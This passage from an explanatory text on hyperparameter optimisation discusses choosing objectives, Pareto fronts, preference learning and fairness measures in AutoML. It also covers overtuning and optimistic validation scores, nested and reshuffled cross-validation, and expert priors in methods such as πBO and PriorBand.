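The result is still not just a matter of taste. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that values may determine how much evidence a claim needs but may not contradict the evidence. The hospital may demand more proof before it calls a patient healthy than before it calls one ill, but it may not record B's misses as 5 because it wants B to win. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view that science should be free of values seems to have lost support among philosophers since 2000. They still disagree about how much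 values affect scientific results. Karaca cites one critic who thinks that a well-known argument about climate models exaggerates the influence of values on estimates of uncertainty.

### A different objective for the same task

People who all care about accuracy can still disagree about the objective. Most searches look for the configuration that is most accurate in a single training run, or on average over several. Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, propose choosing an acceptable accuracy first, then searching for the configuration that reaches it with, say, 99 per cent probability in the fewest total training steps, including restarts. If $p$ now stands for the chance that one run succeeds, the formula from random search, $1-(1-p)^K$, gives the chance that at least one of $K$ runs succeeds, which determines how many runs are needed.

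Suppose that 99 per cent of runs with a low learning rate reach the target after 2,000 steps, while half the runs with a high rate reach it after 200 steps and the rest fail badly. Seven runs at the high rate give a chance of $1 - 0.5^7$, or about 0.992, that at least one reaches the target. They take 1,400 steps in total, so the high rate is better under this objective, though the low rate would almost certainly have the higher average accuracy. Poli and Yilmaz tested 11 kinds of model on five standard datasets and found that their objective consistently favoured unusually high learning rates.

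Poli and Yilmaz found that a single run was enough to reach a modest target accuracy, but that many short runs worked best near the limit of what a model can do. Raising the target slightly may therefore lead the same search to quite different hyperparameters. Their objective also suits only people who have the resources to train a model several times and can tell which run succeeded.

### Searching with several objectives

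A hospital that cannot agree on $c$ could ask the search to reduce misses and false alarms separately. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates, so improving on any of them in one respect means doing worse in another. Here are A and B with three more candidates, tested on the same patients:

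| Model | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | On the Pareto front? | Lowest total cost when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 95% | yes | $c$ is below 2 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 93% | yes | $c$ is between 2 and 6 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 93% | yes | never |
| D | 5 | 90 | 90.5% | yes | $c$ is above 6 |
| E | 15 | 70 | 91.5% | no, B dominates it | never |

The search can discard E, because nobody who dislikes both kinds of mistake would choose it over B, but it has no basis for choosing among the other four. Bayesian optimisation needs only a small change to search for a front. Before each trial, the ParEGO method, for example, combines the objectives into a single score using new random weights, then picks the next configuration in the usual way. Over many trials, the changing weights lead it to different parts of the front.

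Model C is on the front, but no value of $c$ gives it the lowest total cost. It would still be the right choice for a hospital that can do only 140 follow-up tests. B raises 150 alarms, counting the correct ones, which is too many. A and C stay within the limit, with 90 and 130 alarms, and C finds ten more ill patients than A. The hospital therefore has to choose the form of its preference, such as a weight or a limit, as well as its strength.

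*Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) compares limits with fronts for AutoML systems that take fairness into account. A limit is simpler because the search returns one model and the choice is easy to explain. But limits are hard to set in advance, and the search ignores models just outside the limit that might offer a much better compromise. If the limit changes later, someone may have to rerun the whole search, whereas with a front they can just pick another point.

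### Learning a preference from comparisons

People who cannot put a number on $c$ may still be able to compare results, as the users of the animation software did. If a doctor prefers B to A, then $c$ must be above 2 for that doctor. If the same doctor prefers B to D, then $10c + 60 < 5c + 90$, so $c$ must be below 6. These two answers place the ratio between 2 and 6, and more comparisons would narrow the range further. Preference learning is based on this idea. The program searches for the weights that best fit the user's answers, then uses them to score models the user has never seen.

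Inferring $c$ from a user's preferences works only if the program's assumptions fit the user. The doctor whose clinic can do at most 140 tests would prefer C to A, which implies that $c$ is above 3, and C to B, which implies that $c$ is below 1. No value of $c$ fits both preferences, although both are sensible given the clinic's limit.

In *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks that should be accurate but use little energy. They kept copies of each network after different amounts of training, so each configuration produced a whole front, and the search needed a way to score fronts. Several formulas do this, but they reward different things, such as a wide range of models or equal spacing between them. Users may know what sort of front they want without knowing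 which formula would lead to it.

Giovanelli and colleagues first train the network with a few random configurations and show the user pairs of the resulting fronts. They use the user's choices to learn a weighted sum that scores any front, and give this to SMAC as its objective. They tested the method on 32 datasets with simulated users, each of whom answered 28 comparisons according to one of four formulas. When the user wanted a wide range, the learned objective scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.65 for a search that used the correct formula and 0.19 for one that used the formula for even spacing (higher is better). The learned objective did as well or better in 11 of the 16 pairings of what the user wanted with the formula the search used, and was usually only slightly worse in the others.

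The simulated users never got tired or made mistakes, so real people would probably get worse results. The program was also better at learning some preferences than others, perhaps because the weighted sum could not represent all of them well. Giovanelli and colleagues say their method is practically limited to two objectives because people would struggle to compare fronts with more. With three or more objectives, someone would have to decide which two to show.

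Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Comparative Explanations*, try to make the comparisons easier for people. Most explanations of Bayesian optimisation focus on which inputs mattered, but theirs describe how the options' outcomes differ, which is what the user has to judge. In their user study, people given these explanations were significantly faster at finding options they liked. Explanations can also influence users' answers, so whoever designs them has some say in which model is chosen.

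Showing results before asking for preferences also helps people who don't yet know what they want. Lindauer and colleagues say that practitioners often don't know which constraints and preferences matter until they discuss intermediate results with experts in the field. They criticise AutoML systems that people start once and that return a single model. They also report a study in which participants built models by hand for higher-stakes projects because they found it hard to see how AutoML tools worked.

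### Can fairness be one more objective?

Some AutoML systems now treat fairness between groups, such as men and women, as a second objective or a constraint. Two of the most widely used measures are demographic parity, which requires a model to select the same share of each group, and equalised odds, which requires it to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in each group.

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first and 25 in the second are qualified. A perfect model selects exactly those 75 people. It satisfies equalised odds, which requires the model to make mistakes at the same rate in both groups, because it makes no mistakes. But it violates demographic parity because it selects 50 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other. In this example, only a model that ignores qualifications altogether can satisfy both.

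Which measure is better depends on why the shares differ. If "qualified" means that past managers rated similar people highly, and those managers were prejudiced, a model that satisfies equalised odds will preserve the prejudice. Weerts and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this from the data alone, without knowing how it was collected and labelled.

A model can also satisfy a fairness measure without helping anyone. An employer could reach demographic parity by inviting the least qualified women to interview, though few of them would get further. A model can equalise false alarms by raising more in the group that had fewer. Weerts and colleagues think that a search is unlikely to return solutions this extreme, but that subtler versions may be hard to spot.

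Many sources of unfairness lie outside the model. A city could use machine learning to look for benefit fraud, or to find people who have not claimed benefits they are entitled to. No fairness measure inside either project would show that the city should have chosen the other one. In another example, a model predicts which defendants will reoffend. Instead of tuning the model to make fewer false alarms, the authorities could send the people it flags to a community programme rather than jail, which would make each false alarm less harmful.

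Weerts and colleagues conclude that "fairness cannot be automated". This carries some weight because several of them, including Frank Hutter and Matthias Feurer, have spent years building AutoML systems. They still think AutoML can help with the technical work. A well-built system can prevent common mistakes, such as leaking test data into training, and show people the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. It also leaves people more time to examine the data and choose the measure. They cite a 2021 experiment in which ordinary algorithms, tuned with a limit on unfairness, did as well as or better than algorithms designed to be fair. Strong regularisation often made the models fairer.

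The evidence for these benefits is thin. Weerts and colleagues know of no thorough comparison between hand-tuning and automated search when fairness is one of the objectives, so they extrapolate from experiments with a single objective. The nine studies of fairness-aware AutoML they list used between one and four datasets each. Weerts and colleagues also warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Someone who ticks a box marked "fair" may check the result less carefully than someone who built the model by hand.

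AutoML tools don't seem to make it easy to check for bias. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, tested eight of them on hiring data, four with graphical interfaces and four code libraries, including AutoGluon. Very few had displays that compared groups by measures such as demographic parity, and users of the code libraries often had to write their own. Narayanan concludes that the tools leave users, many of whom are not experts, to find and correct bias themselves.

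### One model can have many fairness scores

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how much ordinary decisions affect fairness. They used US census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance. They listed nine design decisions, such as the type of model, whether to use race as an input and how to group ages, and trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations of options. Their fairness score was the largest gap between racial groups in either the share of true cases found or the share of false alarms. It runs from 0 (perfectly fair by this measure) to 1.

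The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly correlated with accuracy, and many models that performed about equally well differed greatly in fairness. A search that optimized only for performance could therefore return a fair or an unfair model, more or less by chance.

The most important decision was how to split the data into training and test sets, in particular whether to keep the proportions of each race or outcome the same in both. Few people would think of this as a decision about fairness, but it explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the cutoff for deciding who counts as insured explained another 31 per cent. One cutoff gave the least fair models with one way of splitting the data but the fairest, on average, with all the others.

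Simson and colleagues then kept the same models and varied only how they calculated the score. They could compare white people with everyone else or compare every pair of groups, leave out small groups, or test only on people from one area, such as Los Angeles. This gave 28 versions of the same measure. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. One model scored 0.638 under the standard method and a perfect 0 under another. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing it, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

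Some of this variation probably comes from very small groups. The smallest made up about 0.01 per cent of the data, and in a group that small, one or two people can move an error rate from 0 to 1. The study covers a single prediction task. Simson and colleagues left hyperparameters at their defaults, so the study does not show whether tuning would make the scores more or less stable. They warn against using the analysis as a search and picking the best-scoring combination.

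### Arguing about a written objective

Defenders of automation can reply that a written objective, unlike a hand-tuner's unspoken one, is open to dispute. If a program uses $c = 5$, a colleague can ask why it isn't 3, change the value and rerun the search.

The work of Simson and colleagues illustrates this advantage. They could calculate 1.7 million fairness scores because they had written every decision as an option in a program. A person tuning by hand could not realistically repeat a project 61,440 times, changing one judgement each time.

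Software can also help people examine a finished search. *DeepCAVE* (Segel, Graf and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive dashboard for finding problems or missed opportunities. But Lindauer and colleagues note that a search tries mostly configurations that do well, so its records give a skewed picture of the whole space. Simson and colleagues therefore avoid adaptive searches when measuring a decision's effect. A random sample works better for this and need not be large. In their study, a random 1 per cent of the combinations, about 600 models, gave almost the same estimates of which decisions mattered most as the full set.

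The reply depends on somebody reading and understanding the objective. When the objective is accuracy, the ratio $c = 1$ appears nowhere in the code, so a colleague has nothing obvious to question. Researchers could make the judgement visible by reporting the range of $c$ for which each model wins, as in the table of five models. A reader who thinks that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm would then know to use B, even if the hospital disagrees about the ratio.

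This needs no extra training if the program records misses and false alarms separately for every trial. The search still has to find B and D, and a search that maximises accuracy will run most of its trials on configurations like A. A search for the whole front is more likely to find B and D, but it has to spread the same budget over more of the space.

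## Can automated search be misled by its own validation scores?

Even when everyone accepts the objective, a search program can only estimate the true error from a limited number of validation examples. Bergstra, Yamins and Cox promised an "unbiased" process. In statistics, an estimate is unbiased if it is right on average. The validation error of a configuration picked in advance is unbiased in this sense, or nearly so, but the lowest of many validation errors is not.

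### Why the best score is too good

Suppose a search tries 20 configurations that all have a true error of 10 per cent, and scores each on 900 validation examples. The number of mistakes varies by chance, so the scores differ although the configurations are equally good. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{900}} = 0.01$$

or one percentage point. If luck affects each score independently, the lowest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value, at about 8.1 per cent. Someone who reports that number is promising almost a fifth fewer mistakes than the model will make. More trials make the problem worse, and more validation examples reduce it. The table gives the average lowest score, using the normal approximation.

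| Trials | 900 validation examples | 9,000 validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 7.0% | 9.0% |

In practice, most programs score every configuration on the same examples, so the luck is partly shared. If the validation set contains many hard cases, all the scores get worse together and the ranking stays the same. Only the luck that differs between configurations affects which one wins. If any two of the 20 configurations have a little over three quarters of their mistakes in common, their scores have a correlation of 0.75. The luck that differs then has a standard error of half a point, and the lowest score averages about 9.1 per cent. The shared luck can still move all 20 scores up or down by nearly a point, and running more trials on the same examples won't reveal it.

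In this example the choice itself does no harm, because all the configurations are equally good. When some are better than others, luck can also lead the search to pick a worse one.

### The gap and overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate two problems that people often confuse. One is the gap between the validation error and the test error of the chosen configuration. The other is overtuning, which happens when the search had a better configuration in the lead earlier and dropped it. Here is an invented search in which the lead changed twice:

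| Trial at which the configuration took the lead | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| 12 | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| 60 | 10.0% | 12.6% |

At trial 12 there is a gap of one point but no overtuning, since the new leader really is better than the old one. By trial 60 the gap is 2.6 points and the search has also overtuned, because it gave up a configuration with a test error of 12.0 per cent for one with 12.6. If $\hat\lambda_t$ is the configuration with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials, the definition is

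$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\hat\lambda_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\ \text{test}(\hat\lambda_{t'})$$

which here is 0.6 points. Schneider and colleagues divide this by the largest improvement over the first configuration, here $15.0 - 12.0 = 3.0$ points, to get a relative overtuning of 0.2. In other words, the search lost a fifth of what it had gained. A value above 1 means that it ended with something worse than its starting point.

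The gap matters to anyone who wants to know how well the model will do, but a search only needs the scores to rank configurations correctly. If every validation error were two points too low, the search would still choose correctly. A search that overtunes can also be useful, as in the example, where 12.6 per cent is still much better than 15.

### An early warning

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that a search can overfit its validation scores, using artificial data for which they could calculate the true error. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each sample with four-fold cross-validation. On average, the validation error fell throughout the search. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the search began to "exploit the meaningless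 statistical peculiarities of the sample".

They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version has one hyperparameter for how quickly the similarity between two cases fades with distance, and the flexible version has one for each input column. By Choi and colleagues' argument, the flexible version should do at least as well with good enough tuning, because the simple version is a special case of it. The simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version did on only one. On a dataset called *heart*, with 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better validation score but got 22.8 per cent of test cases wrong, compared with 16.7 per cent for the simple version.

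On the *heart* dataset, 170 examples were too few to set 14 hyperparameters reliably, and more computing time would not have fixed that. This complicates the advice to make the search space so wide that nobody could call it biased.

Cawley and Talbot also argue that, for choosing a configuration, a validation score's low variance matters at least as much as its being unbiased. A score that is always three points too high still ranks every configuration correctly, but one that is right on average and often misses by three points in either direction can rank them wrongly.

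### How often does it happen?

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the published records of seven large tuning studies, which had used random search or a fixed set of configurations. Each study covered several learning algorithms and datasets and recorded both validation and test scores.

Relative overtuning is unstable when the search gains almost nothing, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Schneider and colleagues therefore excluded runs whose test score never beat that of the first or default configuration by at least 0.001, for measures such as accuracy that run from 0 to 1. This removed about 38.5 per cent of the runs. Of the rest, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning, and 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of their gain. About 10 per cent ended with a configuration that did worse on test data than the first or default one.

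The 10 per cent is therefore a share of only the runs in which the search at some point found a real improvement, or about 6 per cent of all runs. The overall share could be higher, because some of the excluded runs may also have ended below their starting point. Results varied a lot between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15 per cent ended worse than they began.

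One analysis of what makes overtuning more likely used experiments on ten binary classification datasets from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). The experiments include 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of overtuning were about 47 per cent lower with 5,000 examples than with 500, and about 38 per cent lower when the search repeated five-fold cross-validation five times than when it used a single holdout. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost as for a simple linear model. They rose with the number of trials for about the first three quarters of the search, then levelled off.

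### Does Bayesian optimisation make it worse?

Bayesian optimisation uses earlier validation scores to choose what to try next, so it might favour configurations that scored well by chance. Similar configurations tend to make mistakes on the same validation examples, so a group of them can all score well because they happen to suit those examples. The surrogate model can't distinguish these configurations from ones that would also do well on new data.

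Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn tested this in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran SMAC, a Bayesian optimiser, and random search 100 times on each of 64 datasets, with 250 trials per search. To separate the effect of picking the winner from that of the search itself, they measured the gap between validation and test scores for every configuration proposed, not just the leaders. With random search, the average gap should be about zero at every trial, and only picking the winner makes a score too good. With SMAC, the average gap tended to grow as the search went on. The trend was statistically significant on 25 of 29 datasets with two classes and 16 of 19 with more classes, but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets.

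On a dataset called *adult*, the configurations that Bayesian optimisation proposed near the end looked about 0.8 points more accurate on a single holdout than they really were. The configuration it chose looked 2.2 points too accurate, or 1.3 points with ten-fold cross-validation. More validation data did not remove the difference between Bayesian optimisation and random search. The overestimate for Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times as large as for random search with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times as large with 5,000.

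Bayesian optimisation performed better than random search, even though its scores were more misleading. Schneider and colleagues found that in searches of 250 trials, two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC, were slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but lost about a quarter less of their gain when they did. Users of Bayesian optimisation therefore have more reason to distrust the winning score than the winning configuration.

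### Choices made before the search starts

A search can correct for the trials it records, but not for trials someone ran beforehand. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about preprocessing, or preparing the data before training. Someone has to decide whether to fill in missing values with the mean or the median, whether to take logarithms, what to do about extreme values and which columns to keep. These decisions are hyperparameters too. Sauer and colleagues think people in applied fields often try several options by hand without realising they are tuning, and so don't report it. Many tuning libraries make it easy to search over an algorithm's settings, but adding a preprocessing option can take a good deal of programming.

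Suppose a researcher prepares the data in five ways, runs a 20-trial search on each version and publishes the best of the five searches. The paper reports 20 trials, but the researcher picked the best of 100. In the earlier example, where luck is independent across trials, the winning score would average 7.5 per cent instead of 8.1. The published record would omit the other four searches, just as it would not show that a range had been widened after a disappointing run.

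Sauer and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers tuned models on data with no pattern. The winning configuration had a validation error well below that of random guessing, although it could not predict anything. If 100 models guessed independently on 100 validation examples from two equally common classes, the best would typically have a validation error of about 37 per cent by chance, though its true error would be 50 per cent.

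One remedy is to add the preprocessing options to the search space, as auto-sklearn does. This records the choices, but someone still has to list the options, and there is no natural limit to the ways of filling in a missing value. Another remedy is to make these choices in advance, using knowledge of the subject. Sauer and colleagues recommend this for steps that change what the model is predicting, such as turning a measurement into "high" or "low".

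### Nested cross-validation

The standard way to get an honest score is nested cross-validation. With five outer parts, it works like this:

1. Set one part of the data aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other four parts, with its own cross-validation inside them.
3. Train a model on those four parts with the winning configuration and score it on the part set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, and average the five scores.

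Nested cross-validation never scores a configuration on examples that were used to choose it. To measure the effect of skipping this separation, Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier once on all the data, as people often do in a "preliminary study", then cross-validated it with those hyperparameters fixed. The resulting error estimate was lower than the nested estimate on all 13 benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. In many cases, the gap was as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

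Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation. The table counts the models one has to train to tune 100 configurations, including the final model.

| Scheme | Models trained |
|---|---|
| Single holdout | 101 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 501 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 2,501 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, nested in five outer parts | 3,006 |

At two hours per model, training the models in the last row would take one machine about eight months. The extra computation doesn't improve the choice of configuration. The five outer searches may return five different configurations, and the final model comes from a sixth search on all the data, which can overtune like any other. The nested score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including tuning. Repeating the cross-validation five times takes nearly as much computation and gives a better choice, but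 the winning score is still too optimistic.

### Reshuffling the splits

Most software scores every configuration on the same split of the data, which seems fairer than using different splits. Nagler and colleagues tried drawing a new split for each configuration. With a fixed split, all the good configurations may score badly because the validation examples happen not to suit them. With new splits, each good configuration has its own chance of a fair score, so at least one of them is likely to do well.

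In their theory, if a single holdout uses a share $\alpha$ of the data for validation, reshuffling reduces the covariance between the luck of two configurations to $\alpha$ times its former value, so to a fifth if $\alpha$ is 0.2. This helps when many configurations are nearly as good as the best and the scores are noisy. It does harm when the best configuration stands out, or when the luck was almost entirely shared and so didn't affect the ranking. Reshuffling should make almost no difference to cross-validation, which uses every example for validation once however the data are split.

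The experiments mostly agreed. When the score was how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, a reshuffled holdout did about as well on test data as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. When the score was log loss, which heavily punishes confident wrong predictions, reshuffling usually worsened results on small samples. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling slightly increased overtuning over all the settings in these experiments. With a single holdout and the ranking score, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23 per cent but widened the gap between validation and test scores. The wider gap is expected, since independent luck lowers the best score further than shared luck does. So reshuffling can improve the choice of model while making the reported score less trustworthy.

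### When to stop

If the true error starts to rise during a search, one could stop earlier, but the test error is not available during the search to show when. Makarova and colleagues proposed a stopping rule in 2022 for Bayesian optimisation with cross-validation. The search stops once the largest improvement still plausible under the surrogate model is smaller than the standard deviation of the validation error for the best configuration found so far. Further gains would then be too small to distinguish from chance.

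The rule saves a lot of computation, usually with little loss of accuracy, but it is less effective against overtuning. When Schneider and colleagues applied it to HEBO, the runs that overtuned lost about a quarter less of their gain, which they consider a fairly small effect. They suggest that the search may sometimes stop before it finds a truly better configuration. The rule also needs an estimate of the cross-validation score's variance, and statisticians have proved that no unbiased estimate of that variance exists.

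Researchers have tried other ways to guard against misleading validation scores. One is to reserve extra data for choosing among the finalists, but in a 2018 study of 118 datasets this produced worse models because it left less data for the search. In 1997, Andrew Ng proposed picking a configuration ranked slightly below the top, reasoning that the best score is probably the luckiest. This works well when scores are noisy but is too cautious when they are not.

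### The split and the budget can change the winner

In the invented search, someone who set a budget of 50 trials would get the configuration from trial 12, while someone who set 100 would get the worse one from trial 60, even with the same program, search space and objective. Neither could tell from the validation scores which budget was better.

The way people split the data can also change which model wins. Cawley and Talbot compared two classifiers on 100 random splits of one dataset. The first had the lower test error on 64 splits and the second on 36, so a researcher who used only one split would have about a one in three chance of preferring the second. They also compared three classifiers while varying how many random splits the tuning procedure used for one of them. That classifier ranked clearly below the other two when tuning used five or fewer splits, and about level with them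 when it used more.

They also found that a standard procedure was biased, though easy to reproduce. Many papers had tuned each classifier on the first five of 100 splits, then used the median value of each hyperparameter for all 100. Taking the median reduces the effect of luck in any single search, but nobody could do this in practice with only one set of data. The procedure made one classifier look significantly better than two others that Cawley and Talbot had tuned separately on every split, although the three performed about equally well in a fair comparison. It also favored the noisiest tuning methods most.

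The choice of resampling can matter more than the search program. In experiments by Nagler and colleagues, HEBO and SMAC beat random search, but reshuffling the holdout helped all three and narrowed the differences between them. Papers that present a new optimiser often compare validation scores, so the advantage they report may partly disappear on new data.

### Does hand-tuning have the same fault?

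Tuning by hand has the same bias, because a person who tries 20 configurations and keeps the best is also picking the lowest of 20 noisy scores. People also adapt to the scores as they go, much as Bayesian optimisation does. However, they usually run far fewer trials, which reduces the bias. In the first example, the best of 20 scores is 1.87 standard errors too good on average, and the best of 500 is 3.04. A person may also reject a strange configuration that wins by a small margin, although none of these studies tested whether such judgement helps.

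Repeatedly adjusting models by hand in response to scores doesn't always do much harm. According to Schneider and colleagues, a 2019 study of Kaggle competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants submitted many models and saw a score for each one. The risk of overfitting is greatest with small datasets, which are common in medicine and other applied fields.

But the fault is harder to detect when people tune by hand. If nobody counted the trials, readers can't work out how much luck to expect. Sauer and colleagues suspect that some inexperienced users even compare configurations by their error on the training data, which favours models that memorise the data. Nested cross-validation is rarely possible either, because the researcher would have to repeat the same informal process for each outer fold and might not remember which configurations they had tried.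 A program can start each outer search with no record of the others, so its users can estimate how far its winning score is from the model's true performance.

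## Should expert preferences be stated rather than removed?

Someone who has trained the same kind of model for years usually knows roughly which settings work well. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation makes little use of this knowledge. The expert can narrow the search space or pick some of the starting trials, but after that the program uses only the scores. Several researchers who build tuning programs think this wastes information. They want experts to write down their beliefs so that the program can use them, the trials can correct them and other people can read them.

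### Adding a belief to the search

Narrowing a range is a crude way to state a belief, because the search can never reveal that the belief was wrong. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) proposes a softer way, in which the expert supplies a prior $\pi(\lambda)$, a probability distribution for where the best configuration lies. For example, many users of Adam expect its best learning rate to be near 0.001 and could draw a bell curve around that value. A prior on length scales instead describes how smooth the objective is.

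The program multiplies the acquisition function $\alpha$, its measure of how useful a trial would be, by the prior raised to a shrinking power:

$$\alpha_n(\lambda) = \alpha(\lambda)\,\pi(\lambda)^{\beta/n}$$

Here $n$ counts the trials run after the initial ones, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the expert's belief gets. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and the expert thinks setting A is four times as likely as setting B to be the best.

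| Trial $n$ | Power $\beta/n$ | Advantage of A over B from the belief alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about a million times |
| 5 | 2 | 16 times |
| 10 | 1 | 4 times |
| 50 | 0.2 | 1.32 times |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.15 times |

The expert's belief decides almost everything at first, but by trial 100 the program will pick B over the expert's preferred A if the surrogate model's estimate of B's usefulness is just 15 per cent higher.

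The prior must be above zero everywhere, so it never rules a setting out. Most people leave Adam's constant $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$, and a grid that fixed it there would never try the values around $10^{11}$ that closed the gap with SGD on CIFAR-10. A search from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{12}$ could instead use a bell-curve prior on a log scale, centred on the default with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. This prior makes $10^{11}$ about 150 times less likely than the default. With $\beta$ at 10, it multiplies the value of a trial there by 1/150 at trial 10, but by about 0.6 at trial 100.

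$\beta$ is one more optimiser setting that somebody has to choose. Hvarfner and colleagues set it to a tenth of the number of trials, so the power always ends at 0.1. Larger values did better when the belief was good but recovered more slowly when it was bad.

They also prove that when the acquisition function is expected improvement, the worst-case distance from the best possible score is at most $(\max\pi/\min\pi)^{\beta/n}$ times what it would be without the prior. This factor tends to 1 as $n$ grows, so a bad belief does no lasting harm, but the factor can still be large at the end of a real search. For one hyperparameter, if the prior is a bell curve centered on the middle of the range with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range, the factor is about 1.2 when $\beta/n = 0.1$. For six such hyperparameters it is 3.3, and narrower curves make it much larger.

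### How the methods do with good and bad beliefs

Hvarfner and colleagues tested πBO on an artificial function and two simulated tuning problems, with 100 trials per search. They built strong and weak priors near the best configuration and a "wrong" prior concentrated tightly around the worst. With the strong and weak priors, πBO got up to ten times closer to the best score than a standard optimiser that used the expert's favourite configuration only as a starting trial. With the wrong prior, the two optimisers finished about equally close.

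They then used πBO to tune an image classifier on a small subset of ImageNet, with 50 trials and preferences stated as bell curves around the published default settings. After four trials πBO had passed the score that ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached after 50, a speed-up of 12.5 times. On a medical imaging network the speed-up was 2.5 times. The defaults came from the original developers' tuning, which the trial count leaves out. The image classifier's final accuracy was 94.14 per cent, against 93.55 for the previous best with that software. This is a validation score, and some of the gain may be luck from keeping the best of 50 trials.

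Many people don't have the compute to run fifty trials with a large network. *PriorBand* (Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2023) combines expert priors with Hyperband, which trains many configurations briefly and continues training only the best. It keeps Hyperband's schedule but draws new configurations at random from the whole space, from the expert's prior, or by slightly changing the best configuration so far.

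At the shortest training length, half the draws are random and half come from the prior. The odds in favour of the prior rise to three to one at the next length and nine to one at the one after. Once the first round of halving is over, the program takes roughly the best third of the configurations and compares how probable they are under the prior with how probable they are under sampling near the current best. If they are three times as probable under sampling near the current best, three quarters of the draws that would have come from the prior are made there instead. A bad prior therefore loses influence because of the evidence against it, whereas πBO reduces the influence of every prior at the same fixed rate.

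Mallik and colleagues tested both methods on 12 tuning problems, 50 times each, with priors of three qualities. They centred the near-optimal prior close to the best of 50,000 random configurations, the good prior on the best of 25, and the bad prior on the worst of 50,000. To save computing, they did not train the networks but used models that predict the results of training. The table shows on how many of the 12 problems the method with a prior had a lower average validation error than its counterpart without one.

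| Prior | πBO against Bayesian optimisation, 10 trainings | The same, 20 trainings | PriorBand against Hyperband, 5 trainings | The same, 12 trainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Good | 11 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Many of the margins are small, but a good prior clearly helps most early on. After 20 trainings, ordinary Bayesian optimisation had about caught up with πBO. With the bad prior, PriorBand did worse than Hyperband on 11 problems after five trainings and was about level after twelve, but πBO was still behind on 11 problems after 20. On an ImageNet network, πBO had an error of 41.0 per cent, against 26.0 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In this test πBO drew all ten of its starting trials from the prior, so a bad prior spoiled half the budget before its influence began to fade. In the first study, πBO took up to 100 trials to recover.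 Five of πBO's six inventors also worked on PriorBand, so they have reported the weakness in their own method.

Few experts would recommend the worst of 50,000 configurations, so the last row shows a worse case than is likely in practice. The good prior, however, gives the search more help than it appears to. Finding the best of 25 random configurations takes 25 trainings, more than the whole budget of the PriorBand search that follows. Mallik and colleagues meant these 25 to stand for the experience a practitioner already has, which is reasonable, but gaining that experience also took time and computation.

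### When does a belief save trials?

An expert may also have views on how well particular configurations will do, and if those views are right, the search could stop sooner. Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, work out how much sooner for successive halving. The expert gives each configuration $j$ an expected final score $\nu_j$, and $\sigma_0$ measures how unsure the expert is. The program uses a Gaussian process to predict final scores from partial training, and may stop once the amount of training so far exceeds

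$$N_{\text{stop}} = \max_{j}\ \frac{4R\Sigma}{\Delta_j^2}\left[\ln\frac{2R(K/2-1)}{\delta} - \frac{(\nu_*-\nu_j)\,\Delta_j}{2\sigma_0^2}\right]$$

$K$ is the number of configurations, $R$ the number of rounds, $\Sigma$ the uncertainty of the predictions and $\delta$ the accepted chance of a wrong answer. $\Delta_j$ is the estimated gap between the leading configuration and configuration $j$, and $\nu_*$ is the score the expert expected from the leading configuration. The logarithm gives the evidence needed without an expert, and the second term reduces that amount to account for the expert's opinion.

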